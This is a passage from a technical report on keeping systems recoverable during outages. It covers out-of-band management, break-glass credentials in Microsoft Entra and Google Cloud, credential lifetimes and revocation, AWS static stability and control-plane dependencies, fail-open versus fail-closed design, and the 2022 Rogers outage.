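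The objection is stronger for the new entry points. Moore's scan found 6,345 serial console servers on the public internet, and each could give an intruder the same text prompt that an engineer uses in an emergency. Companies can put these servers behind a VPN gateway with strong authentication, but every extra check can also fail during an outage. Prestwich warns that out-of-band access loses its value if security makes it too burdensome to use.

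### What regulators and security agencies expect

CISA and its partners wrote their December 2024 guidance after attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into major telecoms networks. The attackers exploited existing weaknesses, and the agencies had seen no new techniques. CISA recommends an out-of-band management network that is physically separate from the network carrying customer traffic. It says network equipment should accept management connections only from the management network, and devices on that network should not be able to manage each other. CISA also recommends keeping local accounts for emergencies and changing their passwords after every use.

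The agencies encourage operators to follow this advice but don't require it. It still answers the security objection, since agencies concerned with espionage arrived at much the same design as engineers concerned with outages. The two groups would check different things, however. A security reviewer might accept a well-guarded management network whose switches share a power feed with production, while a reliability engineer might accept one on which every BMC can reach every other.

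UK telecoms providers have legal duties covering resilience as well as security. Ofcom expects them to have regard to the practices recommended in its *Network and Service Resilience Guidance* (2023) in design and operation. Ofcom's *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communications Providers* allows them to meet their duties by other technical means. However, Ofcom will use the guidance as a starting point in any enforcement action over an outage, according to *Ofcom publishes updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers* (2026), a summary by the trade body Comms Council UK. A provider that chooses another approach should therefore be ready to justify it.

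The expectations in that summary apply to the network as a whole. They include automatic failover between core sites, fewer single points of failure, and accountability up to board level. Core sites should withstand a loss of mains power for at least five days, and roadside cabinets for fixed lines should have about four hours of backup when new. The summary doesn't mention out-of-band access, but at a core site with five days of generator power, the console server, management switches and modem need to run from the same protected supply. Otherwise, engineers will lose that access while the routers are still running.

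## Emergency credentials that work when normal login fails

An out-of-band network only gets an engineer to a login prompt. The retailer's engineer could log in because the router had its own emergency account. A company's directory in Microsoft's cloud has no built-in emergency account, so someone has to create one before it is needed.

### What an ordinary login depends on

An administrator who manages her company's cloud systems might sign in through Microsoft Entra ID, the identity provider for Microsoft 365 and Azure. After she types her username, Entra may redirect her to the company's own login server, an arrangement called federation. She then gives a second factor, such as a code from her phone. Entra checks her sign-in against the company's Conditional Access policies, which may require a laptop that meets certain security standards. If she has to activate her administrator role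 each time she uses it, a colleague may have to approve, and all of these steps happen over a network.

Each step can fail separately. Microsoft's examples include a company login server going down and a mobile network outage that stops calls and texts to administrators' phones. Approval can fail too. If every top administrator has to activate the role and nobody holds it permanently, there may be nobody left to approve an activation. Missouri S&T (2026), a US university, reported failed Microsoft logins on the morning of 23 February. Microsoft's services were working normally, and the fault was at Cisco Duo, an outside provider of the second factor.

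Login requires every one of these steps to work, so their failures add up. If four of them each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, login works 99.6% of the time, and administrators can't log in for about 35 hours a year. Administrators can also be locked out when every step works as designed, if somebody has set a policy that none of them can satisfy.

### Building an account that avoids the chain

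An emergency account should be stored in the system it unlocks, as the router's was. In Entra, that means a "cloud-only" account, which Entra checks without using the company's login server. Microsoft advises companies to keep emergency access to their own servers separate from emergency access to the cloud, so that neither depends on the other.

Many companies also run Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory, on their own servers. Its built-in Administrator account can serve as the emergency account. Brandon Colley, a security consultant writing for Practical 365, points out that Microsoft's advice for this account assumes somebody can walk up to at least one physical server. A company whose directory servers are all virtual machines has to work out how it would reach one if the virtual environment failed.

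The login secret is now usually a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, proves its identity cryptographically and needs no phone signal. Microsoft recommends keeping these keys in fireproof safes at separate locations. Google Cloud recommends at least two keys per account, in different offices, with the password stored somewhere else. Google Cloud also advises against using software password managers for these accounts. In one Google outage, staff used a power drill on a safe because its combination was stored in the password manager that had failed.

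Dividing a secret makes it harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose staff can open any given safe within an hour 95% of the time. If a company splits a password into three parts and puts them in three safes, staff can assemble it within the hour only 86% of the time. Two full copies in two safes raise that to 99.75%, but a thief needs to open only one safe. If the company splits the password in half and stores two copies of each half across four safes, staff succeed 99.5% of the time and a thief has to open two safes. Storing a hardware key apart from its password involves the same tradeoff.

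Microsoft advises against tying the account to one employee, who may be unreachable in an emergency. It allows personal emergency accounts as an alternative, because they show who did what and let administrators work remotely. Google restricts its own emergency access more tightly. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, recommends limiting it to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. For Google's internal network, it would allow emergency access only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. At a company as small as the retailer, a rule like that could mean someone has to drive to the data centre again.

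Any use of an emergency account should raise an alarm. Microsoft describes a query that searches the login records for these accounts and alerts other administrators if it finds any entries. Each organization chooses how often to run the query, and if it runs hourly, an intruder could go unnoticed for up to an hour. Google Cloud's version also covers failed logins and password changes. Afterwards, reviewers establish whether the login was a drill, a real emergency or misuse.

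That review is limited because, as Barrett and colleagues note, a record of someone opening a powerful interactive session doesn't show what they did in it, and a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record sessions. At Google, teammates review each other's emergency access because they are the most likely to notice when a colleague opens something without a reason.

A cloud-only account still depends on the cloud provider. Microsoft runs a backup login system that can extend existing sessions during an Entra outage, but it covers only users who logged in with the same app and device in the previous three days. An emergency account used only for quarterly tests usually won't qualify, so an administrator who was already logged in may have better access during an outage than one using the emergency account.

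### Current guidance from Microsoft and Google Cloud

The two companies agree on most of the design.

| | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | At least two | Two to five |
| Where they live | Cloud-only, with no federation or copying from other directories | In Google's own directory, exempt from single sign-on |
| Second factor | Hardware key or other passkey, or a certificate; different from the administrators' usual method | Hardware keys only, at least two per account |
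| Access policies | Exclude the accounts from every policy that could block or restrict login | Exclude at least one account from all of them |
| Testing | At least every 90 days, and after staff changes | No set interval |

Microsoft's 90-day interval matches the quarterly testing in the earlier calculation, but an emergency login may break more often than a spare network line, because any new access policy could block it. If the login breaks once a year on average, it would be broken about 12% of the time with quarterly tests and about 21% of the time with the half-yearly drills that Colley suggests.

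Google Cloud also advises against automatic password changes for these accounts. A program that can change a top administrator's password needs the same privileges, which makes it another target for attackers.

Emergency accounts let a few people repair the login system, but everyone else stays locked out until they finish. Google Cloud therefore suggests giving other critical staff a Google password and hardware key in advance, and switching off single sign-on for them if the company's identity provider fails. A company can also keep a second identity provider ready. This backup provider needs an up-to-date list of users and enough capacity for everyone to log in at once. If its security is weaker than the first provider's, the company is less secure while using it. Google Cloud acknowledges that a second provider won't be worth the cost for every company.

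### Why a long password is no longer enough

Microsoft's guidance of June 2024 still allowed emergency accounts to be protected mainly by a password. It recommended a non-expiring password of at least 16 random characters, and described the usual practice of writing it in two or three parts on separate sheets of paper and locking the sheets in separate safes. Microsoft also told companies to exclude these accounts from their normal multi-factor rules, so that a phone network outage couldn't block them.

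In October 2024, Microsoft began requiring a second factor from everyone who manages systems through its main administration websites. A year later it started extending the rule to command-line tools and other programs that change Azure resources. Companies could postpone this second phase until 1 July 2026 but couldn't opt out. Emergency accounts are not exempt, because a thief could do as much damage with one as with any other administrator account. Microsoft says a second factor can block more than 99.2% of attempts to take over accounts.

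Requiring a second factor for emergency accounts is compatible with the advice to exclude them from access policies. JLaw (2024) asked about the apparent conflict on Microsoft's support forum, in *Mandatory MFA for break-glass account vs Conditional Access policies*. A moderator explained that the administration websites enforce the second factor themselves, separately from the company's policies. An excluded account therefore still needs its key, but a mistake in the company's policies can't lock it out.

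Microsoft's written guidance on this point has been less consistent. In the 2024 version, Microsoft told companies to exclude at least one emergency account from all policies. Colley later found no explicit instruction in the guidance to exclude emergency accounts and called this an apparent oversight. The current version restores the instruction and applies it to all emergency accounts. A company that followed the guidance while the instruction was missing could have ended up with emergency accounts that one bad policy would disable.

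The new rule removed the simplest emergency credential, a password that someone could read out over the phone. Whoever signs in must now have the right key or certificate, so a stolen written password is no longer enough to get into the administration websites. Text messages are a poor substitute for a key, and Microsoft will stop accepting its own text and voice codes from top administrators on 1 July 2027, according to its customer notice *MC1426371*.

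The password still matters. *Using Break Glass Accounts with Microsoft 365 Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2022) recommended a good one as an extra layer, although it noted that the second factor made length and obscurity less important. Microsoft's rule also generally doesn't cover Microsoft Graph, an interface that programs use to manage users and settings, so an account with a weak password and no policies applied to it may still be open to attack through Graph.

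### How long a credential should last

Companies often make credentials expire to limit the damage from theft. Google's engineers explain that a thief then has to keep stealing new ones, which gives the company more chances to notice. Even if nobody notices, a routine software update may fix the vulnerability the thief was using.

Short-lived credentials become a problem when the system that issues new ones is down. Joyner and colleagues call such a credential a "time bomb" in an outage that outlasts it. Suppose an outage begins at noon on Monday and lasts 26 hours, and nobody can get a new credential until it ends. An engineer with an 8-hour credential issued at 9 a.m. loses access at 5 p.m., 21 hours before the outage ends. Even if she had renewed it at noon, it would have expired 18 hours before the end.

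A 30-day credential will usually outlast a 26-hour outage. If outages start at random times, there is a 3.6% chance (26 hours out of 720) that the credential has less than 26 hours left when one begins. Joyner and colleagues point out this weakness in credentials issued on a fixed schedule. If the company renews everyone's credentials on the same day, all its engineers could lose access together.

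If someone steals the 30-day credential and nobody revokes it, the thief can use it for up to 30 days, 90 times as long as the 8-hour one.

Renewing credentials well before they expire makes the trade-off less severe. If engineers renew at intervals of R, and the longest outage they plan for lasts D, then the lifetime L has to satisfy

L ≥ D + R

If a credential lasts L hours and is renewed every R hours, it has L − R hours left in the worst case, when an outage begins just before a renewal. With daily renewal, a 50-hour lifetime is enough to survive any 26-hour outage.

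| Lifetime | Renewed | Least time left when an outage starts | Lasts through a 26-hour outage | Longest use to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Every 8 hours | None | Never | 8 hours |
| 30 days | Every 30 days | None | 96% of the time | 30 days |
| 30 days | Daily | 29 days | Always | 30 days |
| 50 hours | Daily | 26 hours | Always | 50 hours |

If emergency credentials last 50 hours, an engineer who returns from a week's holiday during an outage won't have a valid one. A company that plans for a three-day outage needs credentials that last 96 hours.

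Revoking credentials also limits the harm from theft. In *rules of credentials (thread)*, AWS engineer colmmacc (2023) argues that revocation matters more than regular replacement. A credential that lasts a year gives little security, since that is too long for an attacker to have it. One that lasts a few hours works only if the company never misses a renewal. AWS does use very short-lived credentials, but he says they take more resources and care than most organisations have.

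Revocation has to work during an outage too. If every server checks a central database for revoked credentials, losing the database locks everyone out or, if the servers skip the check, lets revoked credentials work again. Joyner and colleagues prefer to send each server a list of revoked credentials, which it keeps using until it receives a newer one. The server should reject any list that revokes its own credentials, so that one bad or malicious list can't disable every machine.

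Microsoft makes a similar compromise with access tokens, the signed passes that Entra issues after a login. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that the service receiving a token normally checks it without contacting Entra. A token can therefore keep working when Entra is down, but a stolen token can also keep working until it expires. The default lifetime is an hour. For software that can respond to revocation notices, Microsoft extends it to up to 28 hours and relies on those notices to cut off stolen tokens sooner. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. A 28-hour token outlasts a 26-hour outage only if Entra issued it in the two hours before the outage began.

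An emergency key in a safe is at the long-lived end of this range. Microsoft says it must never expire, so the company has to rely on the safe and the alarm to protect it. Sessions can be short, because the key can start a new one whenever the last runs out. Microsoft used to recommend updating the account's credentials at each regular check, but it now recommends changing the safe combinations instead. That fits colmmacc's advice to leave a credential alone unless there is reason to suspect theft, because replacing it usually exposes it to more systems.

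### A standing bypass, or a lockout

Security staff have good reasons to dislike emergency accounts, which have the highest level of access, never expire, and are exempt from policies that apply to everyone else. Joyner and colleagues warn that special accounts that bypass revocation are very attractive to attackers, and that one successful attack could make the whole revocation system useless. Emergency access also often skips safety checks, Barrett and colleagues note, so a typing error can do more harm.

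The argument for emergency credentials comes largely from administrators who have locked themselves out. *Conditional Access Lockout* (Grolink99, 2024) describes an administrator who turned on a policy requiring stronger authentication, believing that one administrator was exempt. None was, and the policy also locked out ordinary users. *Locked out due to Conditional Access policy, can't access support* (Beilhartz, 2026) describes a similar policy that locked out all three of a company's top administrators at once. Four days after opening a support case, Beilhartz was still trying to reach the right team, and he couldn't use the support website because it required the login he had lost.

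Some of these lockouts last for weeks. When Bobak (2024) wrote *TENANT LOCKOUT*, one faulty policy had locked Bobak out for almost three weeks. Microsoft ended the lockout by exempting an administrator from the policy, which someone with an emergency account could have done in minutes. In *Locked out due conditional access policy*, Darshan M (2026) asked for help on 6 March, saying the company had no emergency account. Microsoft reported the problem fixed on 20 March.

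These forum posts show that a single policy can cause a lockout and that outside help may be slow. Because they were all written by people in trouble, they can't be used to estimate how common lockouts are. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* says that a company without emergency accounts has no recovery path of its own if a policy goes wrong.

A thief with the emergency account could do far more damage than a lockout, but removing the account wouldn't eliminate that danger. Everyday administrators have the same powers, and because they use them routinely, attackers have more chances to steal their logins. An emergency account adds comparatively little to that risk if its hardware key is kept in a safe and every use triggers an alarm, but it adds a great deal if it has a shared password and nobody monitors it. The case for having an emergency account is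 therefore strong, provided the company will pay for the safe, the alarm and the tests.

### Giving the role to a software identity

Practitioners disagree more about whether a program should also have emergency access. Entra lets software log in under its own identity, called a service principal, with a certificate or secret. Policies written for human users don't apply to a service principal, and neither does Microsoft's second-factor rule, so it could still log in when a bad policy has locked out every person, including the holders of misconfigured emergency accounts.

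*Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, a blog post by a Microsoft employee writing in a personal capacity, reports a LinkedIn and X poll on using a service principal this way. Of 817 votes, 20.2% were for it, 40.0% against and 39.8% "maybe". The post groups the "maybe" votes with those against and concludes that nearly 80% were opposed or hesitant, but 60% voted either for the idea or "maybe". The voters were people who saw the poll and chose to answer, so the results mainly show disagreement among people interested in the subject.

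The most specific objection in the comments concerns two lesser administrator roles that can add new credentials to software identities. An attacker who took over one of those roles could add a credential to the emergency identity and gain full control without opening the safe. Other commenters objected that a program can't provide a second factor as a person does, and that many companies already manage software secrets badly.

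On the other side, two commenters said they had used software permissions to get back into locked directories. One also argued that a firm managing hundreds of customers' systems can't easily look after physical keys for all of them. The post's author leans towards yes for free and developer accounts, whose owners may have no way to prove to Microsoft that the account is theirs, but says only "maybe" for large customers with a dedicated Microsoft support team.

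A software identity makes most sense as a second fallback, because it can still work after a policy mistake disables every human account. It doesn't help if Entra itself is down. A company that wants one should first restrict who can add credentials to it, keep its private key on a hardware device, and set an alarm for any login or change to it.

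## How systems keep running without their control plane

Engineers need emergency logins because they often have to change something during an outage. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, an article by AWS engineers Becky Weiss and Mike Furr, describes how to build services that keep working without such changes. The drawback is that these services may miss new information while a dependency is down.

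### Starting a server and keeping it running

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. When a customer starts one, the EC2 control plane finds a machine, a network interface, a disk and credentials for it. It also installs firewall rules, records the results in the databases of the other services involved, and sends the settings to the physical machine and to the edge of the network.

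The data plane then takes over. Each physical machine keeps a local copy of all the information it needs to route the virtual server's traffic. If the control plane fails, the machine may not receive updates, such as a new server or a changed firewall rule, but the traffic it was already carrying still flows. The virtual server can also reboot without the control plane.

Weiss and Furr give three reasons for separating the control plane from the data plane. Most customers care more about keeping their existing servers running than about starting new ones. The data plane also handles far more requests, often by orders of magnitude, so AWS needs to scale it separately. Finally, the control plane is more likely to fail.

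AWS treats logins the same way. Each region has its own login data plane, essentially a read-only copy of the central list of users and permissions. If the central system fails, customers may be unable to create users or change permissions, but existing users can still log in.

These local copies have to stay up to date. In an essay reprinted in *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (All Things Distributed, 2023), the AWS engineer Colm MacCárthaigh describes how the machines behind AWS's network load balancers fetch a complete configuration file every few seconds and reload it, even if nothing has changed. The file is at its maximum size from the start, with empty slots for future settings, so hundreds of changes take no more work than one. If AWS sent a message for every change instead, a burst of changes would create a backlog, possibly in the middle of an emergency. A machine that receives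 a damaged copy gets a good one on the next round. But a file that is wrong at the source can reach every machine just as quickly.

### Paying for spare capacity in advance

Enough servers must survive a failure to carry the full load. Suppose a company needs six servers and spreads them evenly over three Availability Zones. If one zone fails, the remaining four have to do the work of six, or 150% of their capacity. AWS's *Zonal services* recommends running three servers in each zone, nine in total, so that losing a zone still leaves six.

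A company that runs a service across n zones needs n/(n − 1) times the capacity its load requires, so that the remaining n − 1 zones can carry the whole load if one fails.

| Zones | Capacity needed | Extra cost | Normal load on each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times normal | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 times normal | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 1.33 times normal | 33% | 75% |

This covers the loss of one zone. To survive the loss of k zones, the company needs n/(n − k) times its normal capacity. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March that drone strikes had damaged AWS data centres in the Middle East, leaving two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates "significantly impaired". A customer there would have needed three times its normal capacity, or 18 servers instead of nine, to keep running in the third zone. Even that might not have been enough. AWS said the third zone was operating normally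 but some services there depended on the damaged zones, according to a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

The cheaper alternative is to keep six servers and launch replacements after a failure. AWS considers this less effective because launching servers depends on EC2's control plane, parts of which can fail along with the zone. Each new server may also have to download its settings, register with other services and obtain credentials before it can work. Meanwhile, the remaining servers are overloaded. AWS says automatic scaling works well for changes in demand over minutes to tens of minutes, but losing a zone removes a third of the servers at once.

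The value of the spare servers depends heavily on how long the control plane is out of action when a zone fails. As a hypothetical example, suppose three spares cost $200 a month each, or $7,200 a year, and the company loses a zone once every five years. If launching replacements would take half an hour, the spares save an average of six minutes of disruption a year and break even if an hour of disruption costs $72,000. If the control plane is down too and replacements take five hours, the spares save an average of an hour a year and break even at $7,200 an hour.

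A company doesn't have to run its daytime number of servers all night. MacCárthaigh notes that websites often need only half as many servers off peak, and that scaling up and down every day helps expose problems. A company that needs 12 servers by day and six at night could keep its 50% margin by running 18 by day and nine at night. But static stability preserves only what a system was already doing, so if the control plane fails overnight and is still down in the morning, the company will have nine servers for a load that needs 12.

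Spare capacity is very expensive for a company as large as Uber. Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uber's Failover Architecture* that each of the company's two regions used to have enough capacity for all of Uber's traffic. Average processor use was about 20%, and Uber needed the full reserve for less than 20 hours a year. Renting capacity in an emergency wasn't practical, because Uber would need several hundred thousand to a million processor cores within seconds or minutes, and no large cloud provider can guarantee that.

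Uber instead lets less important services run in the space reserved for critical ones. If a region fails at a busy time, software shuts down the less important services, then restores most of them within an hour on machines taken from batch jobs or, as a last resort, rented from a cloud provider. Uber aims to reduce capacity from 2 times normal to 1.3 times. During a 17-hour failover in January 2026, the batch machines were ready in about eight minutes, and availability for core trips stayed at 99.97%.

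The new design is less statically stable than the old one, because software now has to stop and move thousands of services during a failure. Uber prepared for this with about 43 drills in production. The January failover is good evidence that the design works, but it is one event, reported by the company that built the system.

### Keeping a request inside one zone

Spare servers help only if traffic moves away from the faulty zone. A load balancer moves it automatically when servers fail their health checks, but some software bugs don't show up in those checks, so requests keep going to the faulty zone.

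Weiss and Furr calculate how likely a request is to avoid a faulty zone. If a service runs in three zones and one is faulty, a request sent to a random zone has a 2/3 chance of avoiding the fault. If the request also passes through a second service that chooses a zone at random, the chance falls to 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. For N services it is (2/3)^N. With five services, only about 13% of requests avoid the faulty zone, so a fault in a third of the system affects about 87% of requests.

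If every service instead passes the request to a copy in the same zone, the chance of success stays at 2/3 however many services are involved. This calculation is simplified. For example, it leaves out retries, which might let some failed requests succeed.

AWS builds its most basic services this way, including the NAT gateway, which connects servers on a private network to the internet. This makes them more complicated to run and use, because AWS has to manage a separate copy in each zone, and customers have to set up a gateway and a routing table for each zone. For most other services, AWS considers the simpler region-wide design good enough.

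### How old information goes wrong

A system can run on old information only while it stays accurate enough and nothing in it expires. A machine with an old routing table can't send traffic to a server added after the control plane failed. If 1% of a company's addresses change every hour, about a tenth of a saved list will be wrong after ten hours. A company whose systems rarely change can therefore cope with a much longer failure.

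Leases set a firmer limit on how long a system can run without its control plane. Suppose the retailer has two copies of its order database, but only one may accept orders at a time. The active copy holds a 30-second lease, which it keeps renewing with a coordination service. If that service fails, the active copy has to stop when its lease runs out, because it can't check whether the other copy has taken over. A longer lease would let it keep working through a longer outage, but would also delay the takeover if the active copy itself failed.

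Credentials expire as well. Programs on EC2 servers use temporary credentials that last six hours, according to ysaito1001 in *Avoid extending IMDS credentials expiry unconditionally*. In *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, AWS promises to supply new credentials at least five minutes before the old ones expire. In the worst case, a program's credentials therefore have only five minutes left when the system that issues them fails.

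AWS tries to reduce the effect of this deadline in the software library that programs use to obtain credentials. Under *credentials.rs*, a program that receives expired credentials keeps using them and requests new ones after 10 to 15 minutes. This helps only if the service receiving the expired credentials accepts them. An earlier version also had a bug that extended credentials by up to 25 minutes before they had expired. This could take a short-lived credential past its real expiry time even when the issuing system was working normally.

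Saved network addresses expire more gradually. A program that looks up a machine's address typically stores the answer for a set time, say ten minutes, before asking again. If the lookup service fails, programs lose their saved answers at different times, depending on when they last asked, so only about a fifth of them will have stopped working after two minutes. The delay gives engineers some time, but an engineer who tests a faulty change for two minutes may see few errors and release it everywhere. Saved addresses delayed the signs of trouble in this way during an OpenAI outage.

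Old permissions are a security problem because someone may keep access that the company has tried to take away. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that administrators can't change group membership while Microsoft's backup login system is in use. When Microsoft can't check a condition such as group membership in real time, that system normally assumes it hasn't changed since just before the outage. A company that dismisses an administrator during an outage may therefore be unable to shut her out by removing her from a group.

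Microsoft lets companies turn this behaviour off for individual access policies. The backup system then refuses users if it can't check the policy's conditions in real time, so it may lock out some legitimate users. Microsoft recommends leaving the setting on.

### Keeping old settings, skipping a check or stopping

Microsoft's default is to fail stale, which means using the last good information when fresh information isn't available. Turning the setting off makes the system fail closed, so it stops when it can't make a check. A system can also fail open and carry on without the check.

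In 2026, after two global outages, Cloudflare adopted rules for choosing whether a system fails stale, open or closed. Its systems fail stale where they can. Where they can't, they fail open if the team responsible decides that reduced service is better than none, and closed otherwise.

One of those outages, in November 2025, began with a faulty update to the software that identifies bots visiting websites. Under the new rules, if the software received an unreadable file, it would reject the file and keep using the old one. If it had no old file, it would let traffic through, which might admit some unwanted bots but would keep the websites up.

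Failing open is reasonable for a bot filter but dangerous for a password check. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to break the check. Failing closed is better when letting the wrong request through would do more harm than an outage. This may also be true for some AI agents that lose contact with their supervisors.

Failing stale also depends on recognising that the new information is bad. A program can easily reject a file it can't read, but it may accept a readable one with a wrong setting. Cloudflare therefore also releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if they cause trouble.

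A fourth option is to fall back on a simple default after running on old settings for a while. In *Occamy*, Saran, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose this for a data-centre network whose optical switches connect machines directly for brief turns. A central controller measures traffic and adjusts the schedule every few minutes, giving busy routes more time. If the controller fails, the machines keep using the last schedule. If it stays unreachable for long, they may switch to a default schedule that gives every pair of machines an equal turn.

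The old schedule fits the traffic less well as demand changes. The default needs no traffic data but is slower. In an example with 4,096 racks of machines, the worst-case wait for connections is about 3.2 microseconds with Occamy's schedule and 24 microseconds with an earlier design that always gives equal turns.

To switch to the default, the machines have to coordinate a change during a failure. Saran and colleagues suggest using the separate control network for this, but if that network is what failed, the machines would need another way to agree on when to switch. The controller might also fail halfway through an update, leaving some machines on the new schedule and others on the old one. One proposed solution is to change the schedule one time slot at a time, so that a partial update still works. Occamy is a research prototype, so none of this has been tested in a real production outage.

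Engineers can also make a system fail closed accidentally. Bansal and colleagues found 4,155 cases at Uber in which a service failed because it couldn't reach a less important one that might be shut down in a failover. Some occurred because engineers commonly write code that passes any error back to the program that made the request. Uber now tests new versions of its more important services by blocking their access to the less important ones for five minutes. Over 45 days, at about 8,000 deployments a week, this test found only three new problems, because earlier source code checks had caught most of the others.

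### Keeping the control plane out of recovery plans

A company's recovery plan can depend on the control plane even if its services are statically stable. AWS's *Rely on the data plane and not the control plane during recovery* advises customers to mark every control-plane action in their recovery plans and look for an alternative to each that they can prepare in advance. AWS's *Appendix A* and AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* give more examples.

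| Recovery step that needs the control plane | What to prepare instead |
|---|---|
| Launch servers to replace lost ones | Keep enough spare servers running |
| Edit an address record to send visitors to another site | Store both addresses and let health checks choose between them |
| Create an emergency user, or give an existing one administrator rights | Create the user with full rights and lock the credentials in a vault |
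| Create storage or load balancers in a backup region | Create them beforehand |
| Look up the addresses of the recovery tools | Keep a saved list |

Health checks can redirect visitors without changing any address records. In Route 53, AWS's name lookup service, checkers test each site every few seconds. A smaller group of machines combines the results and regularly sends a complete table of them to the lookup servers. When a visitor's computer asks for an address, the lookup server picks one whose site is healthy. It does the same amount of work whether one site has failed or thousands.

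Engineers can trigger a failover themselves with AWS's Application Recovery Controller, which lets them change a health check's result by hand. AWS recommends saving the addresses of the controller's five regional endpoints and using the command line, so that the failover doesn't depend on the AWS web console.

Some of this preparation is free, such as creating a user or an empty storage bucket, but spare servers cost money. For a company that can't afford enough of them, AWS suggests limiting traffic to what the remaining servers can handle. The service will turn some customers away, but it can keep working for the rest.

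AWS's layout makes this advice harder to follow. The control planes for user permissions, customer accounts, Route 53 and the CloudFront content delivery network are in Northern Virginia. A company with all its servers in Frankfurt still depends on Virginia to create a user or change an address record. It also needs Virginia to create a storage bucket, because bucket names have to be unique across regions, and to create a load balancer or managed database, because each requires a new address record. A plan to build a replacement system in Frankfurt could therefore stall at several points if the control planes in Virginia failed.

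AWS says it keeps the Route 53 control plane in one region to make changes consistent and durable. The Route 53 service agreement, designed around 100% availability, covers answering address lookups but not changing the records.

AWS has since reduced this dependency. On 26 November 2025, about five weeks after a major outage in Virginia tested static stability in practice, it introduced an option that keeps a copy of a customer's public DNS records in Oregon (*Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records*, 2025). Route 53 aims to let the customer change those records again within about 60 minutes of detecting a failure in Virginia.

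Customers have to turn on accelerated recovery before the failure, according to AWS's *Enabling accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records*. They may also have to resubmit changes that were accepted in Virginia but not copied to Oregon in time. An hour is a long time for a website to be down, so companies still need health checks or another prepared way to redirect visitors.

Advice about these dependencies can also go out of date. AWS re:Post advises customers to change a setting because requests for temporary credentials go to Virginia by default. According to AWS's current documentation, those requests are handled locally in regions enabled by default. Opt-in regions still use Virginia unless the customer chooses a regional address.

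According to AWS re:Post, companies usually don't intend to create or change permissions during a failover, and may need to because their plan is untested. One way to find such steps is to rehearse the failover with a login that can use existing resources but can't create, change or delete any. Any step that fails because the login lacks permission probably depends on a control plane.

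## Outages in which engineers lost the means of repair

Major outages at Rogers, OpenAI and Cloudflare between 2022 and 2025 also blocked some of the people or tools needed for the repair, as Facebook's did in 2021. All three began with a routine change. Independent consultants investigated the Rogers outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, while OpenAI and Cloudflare wrote their own accounts.

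### Rogers, July 2022

In 2022, Rogers carried all its mobile, home internet and business traffic over one core network, which the company was upgrading in seven phases. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, during the sixth phase, an engineer deleted a filter from a distribution router, which links customers' lines to the core. The filter had limited the routes that this router passed on. Without it, the core routers received far more routes than their memory could hold and began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report by the consultants Xona Partners.

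A cap on the number of routes that the core routers would accept could have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not set one. Its risk-rating software rated the first phase of the upgrade "high" risk, lowered the rating as later phases succeeded, and rated this change "low". Xona Partners say the low rating excused staff from testing the change in a laboratory. Rogers's chief regulatory officer disagrees. In *Rogers Canada-wide service outage of July 2022*, Woodhead (2022) told the CRTC that testing and review stayed at the highest level. He also confirmed that the deletion was part of the approved procedure, so it had passed whatever review took place.

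At Rogers, the engineer making the change lost connectivity in the same minute and could not close the ticket for the job. The company had a management network, but it relied on the core network. Staff at home could not reach the management network, and neither the network operations centre nor other critical sites had a backup line from another carrier. Most staff also used Rogers for their own phones and internet, so managers struggled to assemble them.

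Some of the company's fallback plans depended on the core as well. In its first letter to the CRTC, attached to *Witness Statement of Ron McKenzie* (McKenzie, 2022), Rogers explained that it could not move its customers to the rival networks of Bell and Telus because staff could not reach its subscriber databases. Those networks could not have carried the extra load of more than ten million phones anyway. The second login factor for Rogers's social media accounts also used a device on the Rogers network, so the company planned to give its crisis team another way to log in. The first public message went out more than four hours after the deletion.

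Rogers staff had to travel to regain access. They reached the operations centre two hours and seven minutes into the outage. Rogers had exchanged emergency SIM cards with Bell and Telus under a 2015 agreement. These let some responders talk to one another, but there were too few cards, and Rogers sent more to its remote sites nearly five hours after the outage began. Teams gathered at central locations where they could re-establish the management connection, and technicians went to other sites to work on routers directly.

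Rogers's technicians then had trouble finding the fault. At first they had no error logs from the failed routers. Rogers had made several changes that night, two of which looked like possible causes. The technicians concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, and not on the distribution routers that were flooding them. At about 6 a.m., Rogers's technology chief warned Bell and Telus to watch for cyberattacks. Finding the real cause took about 14 hours.

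Rogers then disconnected three distribution routers and restarted the rest of the network in a controlled order. It had learned from a mobile outage in April 2021 that millions of phones registering at once could overload the mobile network, so it let them reconnect gradually. In Xona's published timeline, the first customers got service back at 8:32 p.m., nearly 16 hours after the deletion. The outage ended at 7 a.m. the next day, after 26 hours and 17 minutes.

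Rogers has since built a physically separate management network with its own core. Lines from other carriers now serve the operations centre and other critical sites, and at some locations they connect to the console equipment. Everyone on the incident and crisis teams has a SIM card from another carrier, and the routers now have overload protection. Xona Partners judge these measures satisfactory and suggest adding satellite links. They note that Rogers held drills before the outage, but these did not reveal the missing backup lines or the lack of ways for staff to communicate.

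Xona Partners are less sure about automatic undo, which would have helped the retailer in the earlier example. Rogers had not set it up on its core or distribution routers, and the consultants say it is unclear whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. They say in one place that Rogers has since introduced it on the core routers, and in another that the company was still investigating it.

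Rogers is also separating its mobile and fixed-line cores, so that one failure can't stop both services. Woodhead put the capital cost at C$261 million in August 2022, and McKenzie put it at C$286 million two months later. Neither figure covers the management network, a separate and presumably much smaller project.

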